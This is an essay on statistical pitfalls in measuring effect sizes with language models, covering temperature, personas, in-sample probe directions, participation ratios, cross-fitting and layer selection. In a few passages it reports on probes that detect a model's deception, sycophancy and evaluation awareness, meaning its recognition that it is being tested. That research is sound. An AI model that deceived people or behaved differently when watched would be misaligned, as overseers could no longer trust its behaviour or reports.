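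One cause of low variation is a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling software raises these probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model favors one answer over another by 9 to 1, the odds become 81 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 3.5 billion to 1 at 0.1. In the example with fours and fives, d would be 1.6 at a temperature of 1.5, 2.7 at 1.0 and 8.9 at 0.5. At 0.1 it would almost certainly be undefined.

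In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 text-based experiments from Many Labs 2 on GPT-4o and three small open models. They collected 1,000 responses per setup at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 (up to 1.0 for GPT-4o). At the two lowest temperatures, they found 12 effects larger than 4, while no effect exceeded 2.0 in either the Many Labs 2 replications or the original studies. In most of the experiments, the effect size fell as the temperature rose.

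The largest value, 21.6, came from an experiment on how people judge intentions. Participants read about a company vice-president whose decision has either a harmful or a helpful side effect, and they are more likely to call the harmful one intentional. Three of the four models gave these values of d:

| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.12 | 21.55 | 10.39 | not run |
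| Mistral 7B | 6.36 | 4.38 | 3.04 | unusable answers |
| Llama 3 8B | undefined | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o itself strongly favored particular answers, so low temperature can't fully explain its results. At a temperature of 1.0, sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and d was still above 10.

Saynova and colleagues expected temperature to affect only the variance, and their histograms of the answers showed no other shift. But in three cases, a significant effect reversed direction and remained significant as the temperature rose. In an experiment on tempting fate, GPT-4o's d went from 0.18 at temperature 0.5 to −0.17 at temperature 1.0. A change in variance alone cannot reverse the sign of d, so the difference between the means must have changed too.

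Researchers can't keep raising the temperature, because the answers become nonsensical. The team dropped any experiment in which a model failed to give a permitted answer at least 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, only 5 of the 14 experiments remained for two models. At low temperatures, the team counted an undefined effect as a failed replication. This is reasonable when a model gives the same answer in both conditions, but a model that always answered 1 in one condition and 7 in the other would also fail under this rule.

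### One prompt, one model and one style of answer

A fixed prompt template also limits the spread. Sampling the same wording 1,000 times doesn't show how much the answers depend on the wording. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites evidence that seemingly irrelevant details, such as formatting, can change a model's output dramatically. In the questionnaire example, if the average score varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, including that variation would lower d from 4 to 0.4.

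The same review also describes the opposite case. Researchers slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. People adjusted their judgments, but models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. Adding more wordings in a case like this would do little to widen the spread of the models' ratings.

When an experiment uses one model as many participants, the standard deviation reflects only random sampling, rather than differences between people. A thousand answers from one model are like a thousand answers from one person who forgets each question after answering it, so they form a single cluster, in the terms of the previous section. Dividing the effect by their standard deviation therefore gives a result that isn't on the same scale as a d from human participants.

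Post-training may narrow the answers further. A model first learns to predict text by many different authors. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give responses that human raters prefer, which could favor one safe answer where the original texts contained many. All four models in the temperature study had gone through instruction training. Saynova and colleagues note that training on human preferences may overwrite some of the moral and social views a model picked up earlier. They tested no models from before this stage, so their results can't show how much this training narrows the answers.

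### Models in place of human participants

Low variance is especially troublesome when researchers use models to predict how people will behave. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) did this by giving three models the materials from 156 randomly selected psychology and management experiments. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, put the replication rate at 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, add that the models overestimated the human effect sizes. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

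A small spread could cause such false positives even when the answers barely shift. With 100 answers per condition and a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of 0.014 points is statistically significant, and almost any change of wording might move a seven-point rating that much. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects because their samples were too small. Under either explanation, a significant result from a model is weak evidence that people would show the effect, since models produce significant results about as often when the human result was null. The direction of the effect is more informative, because models that always found significant effects but in random directions would have replicated only half of the main effects.

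Models can also overestimate the shift itself. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects but were systematically too large.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured errors in raw units. They had three models predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries would respond to climate messages, on scales from 0 to 100. The models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the regressions' error. These errors aren't divided by a standard deviation, so a small spread in the models' answers can't explain their size.

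When a model's answers hardly vary, a standardized effect can hide an underestimate of the raw difference. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) reconstructed 12 human studies and ran ten models through them at temperature 1.0. In one study, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, but the median gap in the simulations was 0.63 points. The human study's d was 1.3, and a gap of 0.63 would give the same d if the standard deviation were 0.48.

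Across all the studies, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect where people had shown one. When the direction matched, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

### Restoring variance with personas

A common remedy is to describe a different person in each prompt. Hoq and Weninger wrote a persona for each of 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them had also seen an AI-generated label assessing each headline's credibility. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so all the variation came from the personas, headlines and labels.

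The labels had a partial eta squared of about 0.003 in people and 0.002 in GPT-5.2, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.1 in both cases. So answers without random variation don't necessarily inflate d if the prompts vary enough. But in Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, partial eta squared was 0.168, equivalent to a d of about 0.9. Llama's ratings didn't depend on whether a headline matched the persona's politics, so they lacked at least one source of human variation. The standardized values can't show whether the labels shifted Llama's ratings more or the ratings varied less.

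In a pilot study on Many Labs 2, Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* used personas that included psychological as well as demographic traits. The average variance of the answers became 2.4 times as large, and the share of studies in which the models agreed with the human replication rose from 7.7% to 37.5%, which is still low. Such an increase in variance multiplies the standard deviation by √2.4, or about 1.55, so a d of 10 would fall only to about 6.5 if the difference between the means stayed the same.

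More detailed personas don't reliably improve agreement with human results. Liu and colleagues found that adding demographic details to a role-playing instruction slightly improved agreement for eight of the ten models. Adding a life story as well made no difference on average, because it improved agreement for some hypotheses and reduced it for others.

Restoring realistic variance to a model's answers corrects the denominator of d, but the difference in means in the numerator can still be wrong. Estimates of an effect can even get worse as individual answers become more realistic. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompts, the models predicted individual answers more accurately, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of pro-environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2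 points.

### Matched pairs

Even when answers vary widely from prompt to prompt, d can be very large if the prompts come in matched pairs. The paired value from the first section, which Lakens calls d_z, divides by the standard deviation of the differences, while d_av divides by the average of the two conditions' standard deviations. If these two standard deviations are equal, d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between paired scores. The two values are then equal at r = 0.5, but d_z is five times as large as d_av at r = 0.98 and ten times as large at r = 0.995. In human experiments, people's answers fluctuate from one occasion to the next, which lowers r. A model at temperature 0 has no such fluctuation, and two 200-token prompts may share all but a few tokens, so r can be much higher.

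Suppose ratings of 100 scenarios have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the urgent version of each scenario scores 0.3 points higher on average. Then d_av is 0.2. If the two versions' ratings correlate at r = 0.98, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, and d_z is 1.0. Urgency has a small effect compared with the differences between scenarios, as measured by d_av, but it raises the rating fairly consistently, as measured by d_z.

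Lakens generally recommends reporting d_av or a similar measure, partly because readers can calculate d_z by dividing the paired t statistic by the square root of the number of pairs. Readers can use the same calculation to work out which version an unlabeled d is.

A paper may also use both denominators. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and compared 13 features of style before and after. For ten features, such as word length and comma frequency, he divided the mean change by the pooled standard deviation. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, he divided it by the standard deviation of the differences.

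When he asked the models to improve the stories, the average absolute d was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. These averages mix three paired values of d with ten unpaired ones. The paired values were among the smallest, so they did not inflate the averages, but they can't be compared directly with the unpaired ones. For example, the paired d for first-person pronouns was −0.57, which would be about −0.25 as an unpaired d if originals and rewrites correlated at 0.9.

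The percentage changes in the same study show how much d depends on a feature's ordinary spread. Dashes became more than four times as frequent, with a d of 1.12. A measure of the variety of three-character sequences rose by only 3.2%, but its d was larger, at 1.37. Stories differ greatly in how many dashes they contain and very little in the variety of their character sequences, so the same percentage change is many times more unusual for variety than for dashes.

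In a check on 50 stories, van Nuenen found almost the same pattern of effects across features at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, with correlations above 0.96. A correlation would not reveal a uniform change in the size of the effects, but the sizes were probably stable too, because the spread came from differences between the stories, which don't depend on the temperature.

### What a consistent answer can show

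A study that samples one prompt repeatedly describes only how one model answers that prompt at one temperature. Researchers need many prompts to generalize about urgency and many models to generalize about language models.

A study that uses a model's answers to draw conclusions about people also needs data from people. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a model with accurate predictions can give a badly wrong estimate of an effect if its errors are related to the factor under study. They cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%. They recommend collecting some human responses alongside the model's and using them to correct the bias.

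A very large d can correctly describe a model whose answers hardly vary. If a company runs a model at temperature 0 with one fixed template, and the urgent wording raises the questionnaire score almost every time, a d of 4 accurately conveys that consistency. But it doesn't show that a shift of 0.2 points matters, or that the model is twenty times as sensitive to urgency as a group of people with a d of 0.2. Those people also shifted by 0.2 points, but they differed more from one another.

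The researchers' choice of temperature and template also causes some of the low variance. If consistency is the finding, they can report it directly as the share of identical answers at a temperature of 1.0. With an open model, they can skip sampling and read the probability of each answer from the model's output.

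## Fitting a direction and measuring the effect along it

Fitting a direction to the data can make d large by widening the gap between the means, while averaging and near-constant answers do so by shrinking the standard deviation. The researchers in the urgency study avoided this widening by taking their direction from other prompts. If they had computed it from the same 200 prompts they scored, d would have been an in-sample effect, measured on the data used for fitting, rather than a held-out effect, measured on data kept aside. An in-sample effect can be huge even when the two conditions don't differ at all.

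### A large effect from pure noise

Suppose urgency does not affect the activations, so the activations for urgent and neutral prompts are random draws from one distribution. Suppose also that each of the p = 4,096 dimensions varies independently between prompts with standard deviation σ. In each dimension, the average over n prompts has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. With n = 100 prompts per condition, the two averages typically differ by about 0.14σ by chance.

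The difference-in-means direction adds up all these chance differences. Its squared length is the sum of 4,096 squared differences, which averages 2pσ²/n, so the two means lie about σ√(2p/n) apart. Projecting the prompts onto the line through the two means preserves that whole distance. The spread of the prompts along the line is still σ, because every direction is equally noisy. Dividing the distance by the spread gives

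in-sample d ≈ √(2p/n)

For the urgency study, this gives a d of about 9, large enough for every urgent prompt to score higher than every neutral one. Chance differences in fresh prompts are unrelated to the fitted direction, so the expected held-out effect is zero. With 100 fresh prompts per condition, d would usually fall between -0.28 and 0.28.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*. They drew two samples of 50 from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The samples separated cleanly along the classifier's direction. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier, the two groups separated about as well. For a difference-in-means direction, the formula gives a d of 6.3 in this setting.

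### The participation ratio

Real activations do not vary equally and independently in 4,096 dimensions. Many dimensions rise and fall together, and some vary far more than others. The covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each dimension and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes on which the activations are uncorrelated. The participation ratio uses them to estimate how many dimensions the activations effectively vary in:

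PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that the ratio is 1 when all the variance lies along one line and equals the number of dimensions when the variance is the same in every direction. If 40 axes shared the variance equally and the others had none, the ratio would be 40.

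The earlier derivation needs two changes. The squared distance between the means now averages 2 tr(Σ)/n. The chance differences are also largest along the axes with the most variance, so the fitted direction leans toward those axes, and the variance along it is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ). Dividing the squared distance by this variance and taking the square root gives

in-sample d ≈ √(2·PR/n)

With a participation ratio of 40, noise alone produces a d of about 0.9 with 100 prompts per condition and 2.8 with ten.

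Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the participation ratio in four open models, using 240 texts for three of them and 128 for GPT-OSS-20B. One measurement was at the decision token, a control token at the end of the prompt where the model's choice to refuse or comply can be read. Others covered the content tokens, which carry the text of the request. The noise-only effects in this table follow from the formula:

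| Model | PR at the decision token | Noise-only d, n = 100 and n = 10 | PR for the average of content tokens | Noise-only d, n = 100 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 0.54 and 1.7 | 40.4 | 0.90 and 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.41 and 1.3 | 32.7 | 0.81 and 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.45 and 1.4 | 26.7 | 0.73 and 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 0.43 and 1.4 | not measured | |

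Rescaling each dimension to the same variance raised the ratio for GPT-OSS-20B to 12.8. At the last content token alone, the ratios were higher, from 42 in Qwen to 97 in Llama.

The participation ratio also changes with depth. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions and found ratios of roughly ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last layer. With 100 prompts per condition, noise alone would give an in-sample d of about 0.45 in the middle layers and 1.2 at the last. A researcher who plotted in-sample d by layer could mistake this rise for evidence that a concept emerges late in the model.

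Comparisons between datasets have the same weakness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better on datasets whose two classes were further apart, in standard deviations, along the difference-in-means line. If the datasets differed in size, ranking them by in-sample separation would be unreliable, because noise would inflate the separation more in the smaller datasets.

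The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the participation ratio is small. Suppose one dimension holds half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The ratio is then about 4, and with 100 prompts per condition the formula gives an in-sample d of 0.28. The typical value is close, at 0.31, but d would exceed 1 in about one study in nine. This happens when the two conditions have nearly the same average in the dominant dimension. The fitted direction is then nearly perpendicular to that dimension, so the spread along the fitted direction is tiny.

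Reblitz-Richardson found such domination in another set of activations from content tokens. A single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, and the ratios were 1.0 and 1.5. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the ratios to 39 and 89. Researchers who rescale this way should use the rescaled ratio in the formula, because rescaling also changes the direction they fit.

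A participation ratio (PR) estimated from too few texts tends to be too low, and an estimate from N texts can't exceed N − 1. For roughly normal data, 1/PR in the sample is about 1/PR in the population plus 1/N, so a measured PR of 40 from 240 texts suggests a population value near 48. *Intention Collapse* (2026) checked for this problem by recomputing the ratio on subsamples of 25 to 200 examples.

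### Adding a real signal

Now suppose that urgency does shift the activations, and that the true means lie D standard deviations apart. A researcher who knew the true direction would measure d = D. The fitted direction combines the true difference with chance differences. If all dimensions are equally noisy, the squared distance between the sample means is about σ²(D² + 2p/n), which gives

in-sample d ≈ √(D² + 2p/n)

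In fresh prompts, only the true difference recurs, and the fitted direction captures only part of it. The cosine of the angle between the fitted and true directions is about D/√(D² + 2p/n). Multiplying D by this cosine gives

held-out d ≈ D² / √(D² + 2p/n)

For D = 3, these formulas give the following values:

| Prompts per condition | In-sample d, 4,096 dimensions | Held-out d, 4,096 dimensions | In-sample d, 40 dimensions | Held-out d, 40 dimensions |
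|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.8 | 0.31 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.94 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With 4,096 dimensions, 100 prompts per condition and a true effect of 3, the in-sample effect is 9.54, about three times too large, and the held-out effect is 0.944, about three times too small. The in-sample value is hard to tell apart from noise, which alone would give 9.05. The held-out value is correct for the fitted direction but understates how far apart the two conditions are. If the noise is equal, multiplying the two values cancels their errors, so the square root of 9.54 × 0.944 recovers the true effect.

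The columns for 40 dimensions are closer to what the measured participation ratios suggest. In those columns, the in-sample and held-out effects are nearly equal with 100 prompts per condition but far apart with ten. Real activations may not behave like 40 equally noisy dimensions, however. The held-out effect also depends on whether the true difference lies along axes with high or low variance.

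*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) shows the same loss in classification. It proves that a classifier based on estimated means can perform as poorly as random guessing, even when the two groups are perfectly separable, because small errors in thousands of dimensions add up. In the example with D = 3 and 4,096 dimensions, the best possible direction classifies 93% of new prompts correctly, while the one fitted to 100 prompts per condition classifies 68% correctly. Fan and Fan reduce the noise by keeping only the dimensions with the strongest differences, but choosing those dimensions is another step that uses the labels.

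### Directions that separate any labels

A difference-in-means direction runs from one group's average to the other's, regardless of the spread around them. Fisher's linear discriminant accounts for that spread. It is the direction with the largest ratio of between-group to within-group variance, and therefore the largest in-sample d.

With enough dimensions, that maximum is infinite. Suppose we want a direction that gives every urgent prompt a score of exactly 1 and every neutral prompt a score of exactly −1. Each of the 200 prompts gives one equation, and the unknowns are the direction's 4,096 weights and an offset. With more unknowns than equations, a solution exists unless some of the equations conflict. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, use the term complete data piling for the case where all samples in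 a group get the same score. This becomes possible once the number of dimensions reaches the number of samples minus one, which is 199 in the urgency study. The standard deviation within each group is then zero, however the prompts are labeled.

The in-sample effect size is inflated well before that point. With 100 prompts per condition and no real difference between conditions, a difference-in-means direction in 150 equally noisy dimensions gives an in-sample d of about 1.7, and Fisher's discriminant gives about 3.6. In 190 dimensions, the values are about 1.9 and 10.

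Separating the groups takes even fewer dimensions if each group doesn't have to project onto a single point. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, describe a result by Thomas Cover for balanced labels unrelated to the data. In large samples, some linear boundary almost always separates the two labels perfectly once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of samples. For 200 prompts, the threshold is about 100 dimensions.

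This can happen even when the participation ratio is low. Candès and Sur note that a separable dataset stays separable when it is stretched or rotated, so a discriminant can use dimensions that hardly vary and contribute almost nothing to the participation ratio.

Most probes fall between the two extremes because researchers regularize them, which means penalizing large weights. For support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier, Carmichael and Marron proved that the fitted direction is exactly the difference in means when regularization is strong and the groups are equal in size. They also proved that with weak regularization in high dimensions, it behaves like a data-piling direction. To judge an in-sample effect from a probe, a reader therefore needs to know the strength of the penalty as well as n and p.

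### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Testing a classifier on its own training data is a well-known error. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues knew of no published example in their field when they wrote *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They were concerned with a subtler version, in which researchers use all the data to select what to analyze and only then split it for training and testing. They call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results.

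Their main example used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other, they judged whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, revealed the object's category and the task. The scanner measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers used data from all the scanning runs to select voxels, keeping every one in the region whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones.

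The classifier identified both category and task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. The analysis was circular because the researchers had selected voxels that happened to differ in the same way in the odd and even runs, so the test runs were no longer independent of the training runs. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for task also fell to chance, while accuracy for category fell to about 75% and remained significant.

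In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by testing where A exceeded D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. This comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Despite the correction, the selection had biased the estimate by favoring voxels in which noise raised the response to A.

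They also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

The equivalent error in the urgency study would be to pick the 100 dimensions that best separate all 200 prompts, and only then split the prompts and fit a direction on one half. The next section covers a similar risk in choosing among ready-made layers or features.

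### Splitting by prompt and topic

The simplest remedy is to fit the direction on some prompts and measure d on others. All the tokens of a prompt, and any near-duplicates of it, must stay on the same side of the split. Suppose the 100 prompts in each condition were 50 originals and their 50 paraphrases, and each original went into the opposite half from its paraphrase. If the chance variation in the two versions correlated at 0.9, and the participation ratio were 40, noise alone would produce a "held-out" d of about 1.1. Keeping both versions in the same half would reduce the expected d to zero.

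Splitting matched pairs between the halves causes the opposite problem. If an urgent prompt is in the fitting half and its neutral twin is in the test half, the content they share counts toward urgency in one half and against it in the other, which pushes the held-out effect below its true value. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, avoided this by keeping pairs together when they chose a layer by cross-validation.

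Splitting by topic is stricter. The researchers could fit the urgency direction on prompts about office work and test it on prompts about medicine and travel. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) similarly held out whole continents and time periods. It fixed the layer in advance for these tests because the existing training set contained items from every continent and period. It also computed the principal components (the main axes of variation) from the training items alone.

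Any split makes the direction noisier and the estimate less certain. In the example with D = 3 and 4,096 dimensions, fitting on 50 prompts per condition instead of 100 lowers the expected held-out d from 0.94 to 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.2 from the 50 test prompts per condition. With 40 dimensions, the expected held-out d falls only from 2.9 to 2.8. Splitting by topic adds further uncertainty, because ten topics provide only ten independent clusters, however many prompts they contain.

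### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data. The researchers divide the prompts into, say, five parts, fit a direction on four, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored each part once. Every prompt then gets a score from a direction fitted without it. In the same example, they would fit each direction on 80 prompts per condition, and the expected held-out d would be 0.85.

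The five directions differ slightly, so their scores are not on exactly the same scale, and computing d within each part and averaging the results is safer. The standard error is also only approximate, because any two directions share most of their fitting data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that selection has to start afresh in each round. If the researchers also choose dimensions or set a penalty, they must do so five times, each time without looking at the part they are about to score. This takes almost no extra computation for a difference in means, but it can take a lot for probes that are slow to train.

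Neuroscientists use a related method to estimate the distance between two conditions without scoring individual observations. *Representational models* explains that the ordinary distance between two noisy averages is too large on average, because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to remove this bias by computing the difference between the conditions separately in two independent parts of the data and multiplying the two difference vectors entry by entry. Errors in one part are unrelated to errors in the other, so their products average to zero.

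In the example with D = 3 and 4,096 dimensions, the true squared distance is 9. The ordinary estimate from 100 prompts per condition would be about 91. Multiplying the differences from two halves of the data would give 9 on average, with a standard error of about 2.7. This estimates the distance between the conditions, which the held-out d understates, but it doesn't provide a direction for scoring new prompts.

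### Refitting the direction for shuffled labels

A permutation test can use all the prompts for both fitting and testing. Wei and colleagues call their version DiProPerm, for direction, projection and permutation. The researchers fit a direction, project the data onto it and compute the difference between the groups. They then shuffle the labels, fit a new direction and compute the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original.

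The test is valid only if researchers refit the direction after each shuffle. If they kept the original direction and shuffled only the labels of the projected scores, most shuffled values of d would lie within 0.28 of zero, and the d of 9 from pure noise would look highly significant. With refitting, the shuffled values also center on 9, so the original value is not unusual.

The choice of statistic also affects how easily a real difference can be detected. For D = 3, the in-sample d of 9.5 is only about one standard deviation above the shuffled values, which have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The raw distance between the means is 9.5σ, which is nearly five standard deviations above its shuffled values, since those center on 9.05σ with a standard deviation of only 0.1σ. The difference is harder to detect with d because dividing by an estimated spread adds noise.

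Wei and colleagues found another reason to prefer the raw distance. They compared two samples that had the same mean but different distributions. A test based on the t statistic, which, like d, divides by the spread, rejected the hypothesis of no difference, while a test based on the raw distance did not. They proved that the raw-distance test is valid for comparing the means of groups with unequal covariances if the data are normal and the groups are the same size. This matters for the urgency study if urgent prompts vary more than neutral ones.

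The R package *diproperm* (2020) implements the test and offers the difference in means as one of its directions. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) suggests using only balanced shuffles, which would relabel exactly 50 of the 100 prompts in each condition. When a real difference exists, shuffles that leave most labels in place still contain part of it, which makes the original value look less unusual. Balanced shuffles reduce this problem and can make the test much more powerful.

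The test requires a new fit for every shuffle, and it yields a p-value without correcting the inflated d. Researchers can combine it with held-out data to obtain both. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) evaluated probes on held-out sentences, for example by fitting on 1,600 sentences and testing on the remaining 400. It compared them with null probes fitted in the same way to shuffled labels, and required a margin of at least 5% over the null probes before it counted a probe as successful. (Random directions that match the covariance of the activations are a different kind of control, covered in a later section.)

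### Held-out prompts from the same template

All these methods remove effects that depend on which prompts happened to be in the sample, but not effects of something all the prompts share. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows this for directions trained by intervening on a model's activations, dividing a direction's effect into a part shared by all items and a part specific to each. On new items from the same distribution, the specific part averages to zero, but the shared part remains in full, including any artifact common to every item. If every urgent prompt in the urgency study opened with "Deadline today:", a direction that detected the word "deadline" would pass a held-out test on more prompts of that form.

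In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a direction depends on such wording, using evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs of wordings around identical tasks. Directions fitted to the same pair of wordings but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions fitted to different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

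A single task recovered the direction for a given wording almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.99. Adding more tasks would therefore make the estimate look more reliable without making it more general. If all dimensions were equally noisy and the two wordings separated their conditions equally well, a similarity of 0.37 would reduce a held-out d of 5 to about 1.9 on the other wording. The 0.99 similarity partly reflects Noël's design, which kept the tasks identical. In another researcher's dataset, where the items varied in wording, a single item recovered the direction with a similarity of only 0.14.

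Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception, using true facts that the model was told to complete either honestly or deceptively. On held-out facts, three of the five probes ranked every deceptive example above every honest one. On a dataset of role-playing scenarios, where the deception lay in the answer itself, the best probe ranked a deceptive example above an honest one only 71% of the time, which corresponds to a d of about 0.8 if the scores are normally distributed. On a third dataset, which varied only the context and kept the answers identical, as the training data did, the best probe still reached 99%.

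The drop on role-playing may be due to the model as much as the template, since a similar probe in an earlier study reached 96% on the same scenarios with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. A drop that looks small in percentages near 100 can also be a substantial loss. Bajwa and Poesio write that performance barely dropped on datasets that kept the training format, including one on which their best probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) went from 98% to 88%. In d, that is a fall from about 2.8 to 1.7.

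## Picking the best layer, token position or feature

Measuring d on held-out prompts removes the bias from fitting a direction only if the researchers decide beforehand which result to report. In the urgency study, they chose the sixteenth layer in advance. If they had instead fit a direction at each of the 32 layers, measured d for each on fresh prompts, and reported the largest value, each of the 32 estimates would be sound, but the largest would tend to be too high because it could be the largest partly by chance.

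When many bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

If urgency has no effect at any layer, each held-out d varies around zero with a standard error of √(2/n), where n is the number of test prompts per condition. The largest of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.07 on average, so

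expected largest d ≈ 2.07 × √(2/n)

This gives a d of 0.29 with 100 prompts per condition and 0.93 with ten. The second value rises to about 1.0 because d has heavier tails than a normal distribution in samples that small. With ten prompts per condition, a search over layers would therefore typically find a d above Cohen's threshold for a large effect even when there is no true effect.

Estimates from real layers are correlated. In models like Llama, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so neighboring layers carry much of the same information and their estimates err in the same direction. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it from 0.29 to 0.09. Correlations are probably higher between neighbors than between distant layers. If the 32 layers formed eight blocks of four,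 with estimates identical within a block and independent between blocks, the multiplier would be 1.42 instead of 2.07, and the expected maximum would be 0.20.

Researchers rarely search over layers alone, however. They can also choose a token position, a pooling rule (such as the average over tokens, the maximum or the last token) or a sparse autoencoder feature. These values are for 100 prompts per condition and no real effect:

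| Search | Candidates | Expected largest d |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 32 | 0.29 |
| 32 layers and 3 pooling rules | 96 | 0.35 |
| 32 layers and 200 token positions | 6,400 | 0.53 |
| 65,536 features at one layer | 65,536 | 0.61 |

The calculation treats the candidates as independent, so it overstates the maximum when their errors are positively correlated. The maximum also grows slowly, roughly with √(2 ln m) for m candidates, so going from 32 candidates to 65,536 only doubles it. Sample size matters more. With ten prompts per condition, the best of 65,536 features would reach a d of about 2.6 by chance, even if feature activations were normally distributed. Most features are inactive on most texts, which makes estimates from small samples even less stable.

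Steering adds another choice, the steering strength. Suppose researchers try 22 layers and five strengths, and score each of the 110 settings on 50 questions. If every setting had a true success rate of 80% and the errors were independent, the best would score about 93% on those questions but only about 80% on new ones.

### Choosing a layer on the test data

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much this kind of selection matters. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the models are networks trained on large collections of these recordings. The researchers tested five public models and one of their own on three datasets, using both trained and random weights, which made 36 combinations. For each combination, they trained a probe at every stage of the model, from input to output, on activations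 averaged over each five-second recording.

For each combination, they picked the stage with the highest score on the test data. They also picked the stage with the highest score on separate validation data, then scored it once on the test data. Picking on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

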